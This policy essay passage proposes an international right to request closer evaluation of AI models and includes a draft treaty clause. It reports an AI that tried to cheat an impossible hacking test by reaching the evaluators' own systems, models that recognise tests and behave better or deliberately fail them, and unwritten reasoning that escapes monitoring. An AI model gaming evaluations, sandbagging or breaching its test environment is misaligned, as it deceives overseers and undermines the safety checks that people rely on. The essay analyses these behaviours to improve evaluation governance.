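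Sometimes a faulty test causes a surprising result. UK AISI describes a hacking test that staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model they were testing tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. A state that submitted a surprising result from its own laboratory might therefore learn that its test was faulty.

### Who may ask, and for how much work

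Under the CTBT, any State Party may request an analysis without showing that its suspicion is well founded. An AI evaluation service could keep the threshold nearly as low. But a request creates work for a company and may expose its secrets, and a government could use repeated requests to slow down a foreign competitor. The state should therefore have to say what it wants to know and why the routine results don't answer it.

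The organisation should also be able to ask for a better estimate, as it can with special studies. Companies and individuals would have to go through their government.

A right to request closer evaluation would need a clearer limit on effort than the CTBT's "reasonable efforts". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates very roughly that a limited audit of a leading AI company would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a deeper one lasting several months $1 million or more. Answering one question about one model should cost less, since these audits also examine how the company is run. Even so, 20 requests a year at $200,000 each would cost $4 million.

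A cap on working days should also cover computing, which can cost more than staff. If one attempt at a long hacking task costs $50, 50 attempts cost $2,500 and 1,000 cost $50,000. The requesting state should pay for any staff time or computing beyond the cap.

### Protecting secrets

A model's weights are its developer's most valuable secret. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators work on the developer's premises or through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. They also recommend temporary accounts, non-disclosure agreements and logs of everything the evaluators open.

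But the evaluators have secrets too, such as which skills they are testing. The European Commission can require the developer to switch off its logs. This would keep the evaluators' secrets from the developer but leave the developer less protected against theft by an evaluator. An independent custodian could instead keep the logs sealed and open them only if there were signs of a leak.

An evaluator's nationality would matter more than an analyst's does at the International Data Centre in Vienna. An engineer with access to the weights might take the whole model home to a rival country, while a seismologist can take home little of value from studying a tremor. There would be a good case for letting the developer's home state object to particular evaluators, provided it could not reject all of them. Charnock and colleagues also warn that evaluators who work with several companies may unintentionally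 pass on know-how.

Unlike re-reading a seismogram, evaluating a model carries the risk that the model gets out of the test environment, so the computers have to contain it as well as protect it from theft. After the Mythos 5 incident, UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. Before resuming them, it tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A new international body would take on work that recently went wrong at one of the most experienced institutes.

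### Should every state see a dangerous result?

An expert technical analysis goes to every State Party that wants it. This works for nuclear monitoring, because knowing how deep a tremor was does not help anyone build a bomb. But an AI evaluation might contain a working attack on a power station's control system and the exact prompts that made a model carry it out, and it would be reckless to send those to every member.

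Giving the full report only to the requesting state would be worse in one way, because states could use requests to obtain weapons. A government could ask whether a model can break into a certain type of equipment and receive tested break-in methods in reply.

It would be better to split the report. Every state would receive the question, the model version, the type of access, the number of attempts, the results with their margins of error, and the main doubts. The prompts, transcripts and attack code would stay in a secure facility. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar split for company audits, with summaries for outsiders and full reports for directors and, in some cases, regulators.

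States would then have to trust a summary they could not check. A second team, with members from other countries, could repeat part of the work inside the facility and report whether it got the same result. This would cost more, but without it an accused developer could say that the hidden evidence was wrong.

Even a summary can be dangerous if it reveals that a model with published weights is unusually good at attacking water systems, because criminals will know which model to download and nobody can recall it. A short delay before publication would give water system operators time to improve their defences. The delay should have a fixed maximum, perhaps 60 days, or governments would be tempted to extend it whenever the result embarrassed them.

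### Can the evaluators avoid a verdict?

The IDC leaves judgements about an event to states. AI evaluators would find it harder to do the same if the agreement set a numerical limit. If the limit were 10 per cent and they reported a success rate of 15 per cent, with an interval of 13 to 17, the result would already show that the model was above the limit.

The result depends partly on how evaluators test the model. If it succeeds in 4 per cent of attempts under ordinary prompting and 15 per cent after fine-tuning, the choice of method decides whether it passes. The agreement would therefore have to specify the kind of access, the tools and the amount of effort to be used in the evaluation. Otherwise, the evaluators would be setting the rule themselves while appearing only to measure the model's performance.

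The states would also have to decide how to treat intervals that include the 10 per cent limit, such as the 1.1 to 13.5 per cent from 50 attempts. A cautious rule would require the whole interval to be below the limit, so the model would fail until more tests showed that it was. A rule that favoured developers would require the whole interval to be above the limit before anyone could object. Both rules are workable, but the states have to choose one before they know whose model it will affect.

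Once those choices are made, the evaluators might as well say whether the result exceeds the limit. Otherwise, the governments with the most to gain from a wrong answer would be left to compare the two numbers themselves. States would still have to decide, for example, whether the developer was at fault, whether its safeguards reduced the danger enough and what the developer should do next.

When there is no numerical limit, as in most investigations of a cause, evaluators should reserve judgement much as the IDC does. Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion from a three-week audit: "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". A minister could easily mistake that for proof of safety, just as a hasty reader could have thought Floyd's first statement on Lop Nor cleared China.

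### Models that recognise tests

An AI model may behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested, whereas an earthquake is unaffected by a nearby seismometer. The most advanced models now look for such signs very often. UK AISI published findings on this on 2 December 2026. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning.

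Considering the possibility is not the same as acting on it, and the evidence about the effect on behaviour is mixed:

- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to a task saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34 to 7 per cent. For the previous version it fell only from 57 to 53. The experiment took a couple of days, and its author calls the results very tentative.
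- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests. Simply telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring did, and a false description pushed the results the other way.
- cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's own finding that recognising a test shaped a concrete choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

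Evaluators cannot correct for this effect by adding a fixed margin, because it can raise or lower the measured rate. Running more attempts does not correct it either. Suppose a model would succeed in 12 per cent of real break-ins but recognises two-thirds of the tests and deliberately fails them. Its measured rate would be 4 per cent. After 1,000 attempts, the evaluators would report an interval of 3.0 to 5.4 per cent, which is below the limit of 10 per cent even though the model's real rate is above it.

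Reading the model's reasoning is a less dependable check than it used to be. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) concludes that models recognise tests considerably more often than they say they do. According to 凤凰网, UK AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any steps, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model. A model that can do that much unwritten work could also decide to fail a test without the transcript showing it. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical report on the AISI findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

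Evaluators can reduce the problem. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated coding work at an AI company. The models of the time could not reliably distinguish the simulations from real work, though newer models may be better at it. Evaluators can also describe the same task in several ways and report how much the results differ. For questions about ability, fine-tuning a model on a correct answer may stop it from failing deliberately, as it did in the sandbagging experiment. Fine-tuning is less useful for questions about how a model chooses to behave, because it changes the behaviour being tested.

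Bad results deserve more weight than good ones. A model that breaks into a network during a test is capable of doing so, whatever it believed about the situation, while a model that doesn't may have held back because it recognised the test. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning suggests it believed it was in a simulation.

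### A draft clause

The following wording is this reference's own, and no government or organisation has proposed it. The figures are starting points for negotiation.

> 1. Any State Party may ask the Secretariat to evaluate a declared model more closely, to make a routine test result more precise or to investigate the cause of a specific event or result. The request shall state the question, explain why existing results do not answer it and include the relevant evidence the State Party holds.
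> 2. Each State Party shall ensure that developers under its jurisdiction keep every declared version, the software needed to run it and its complete test records for five years. It shall ensure that the Secretariat has the access it needs within 10 working days of a request and keeps that access for at least 20 working days.
> 3. The Secretariat shall pay for up to 60 working days and an agreed amount of computing for each request. The requesting State Party shall pay for any further work.
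> 4. The Secretariat shall send its findings to all States Parties at the same time, including the methods, margins of error and remaining doubts. It shall withhold trade secrets and any details that could help someone cause serious harm. A separate team shall check the findings against the withheld material.
> 5. The Secretariat shall state whether a result exceeds a limit set in this agreement. The States Parties shall decide whether there has been a breach and what should follow.

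### Objections to the clause

The right covers only declared models, so it would not reveal a secret one, whereas the test-ban network can detect an explosion that a government is trying to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly notes that some simpler checks would miss AI systems in non-public use, including those that carry out cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues describe a "treaty-grade" level of auditing that could detect hidden training and secret copies, but they thought it might not be feasible before late 2027 even with large investments. Until such auditing is feasible, the right would be most useful for the widely used models that small states are most likely to encounter, and almost useless against a government determined to cheat.

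The countries that matter most, the United States and China, may refuse to sign because they would have to let international staff work with models that they may regard as strategic assets. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers would make this easier to accept, but evaluators would then depend on equipment the developer controls. An agreement could begin with queries and fine-tuning through an interface, which would answer many questions about what a model can do. A government might still refuse if it expected its rivals to choose the questions.

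Evaluations might also arrive too late. Ten working days for access and 60 for the work add up to 14 weeks. UK AISI tested Mythos 5 in July 2026, and by November Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2. A finding about the older model would still help to explain a past attack, and it would still apply to stolen or published copies, which remain in use long after the developer has replaced the model. But the clause does not require a preliminary answer, and a government deciding whether to allow a new model into its hospitals would find one after two weeks more useful than a complete answer after 14.

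The hardest objection to answer is that a clean report could do harm. A developer would quote it in advertisements, and a government without experts might rely on it, even though the model may have recognised that it was being tested. Paragraph 4 requires the Secretariat to disclose its remaining doubts, but readers may ignore them. One remedy would be to bar developers from citing a report as proof of safety, which the home state could enforce at least against its own companies. Another would be to prohibit reports on models that often recognise tests from claiming that the model lacks a capability, and limit them to the capabilities evaluators found. Such reports would disappoint a government hoping for reassurance, but they would be closer to what the evidence can support.
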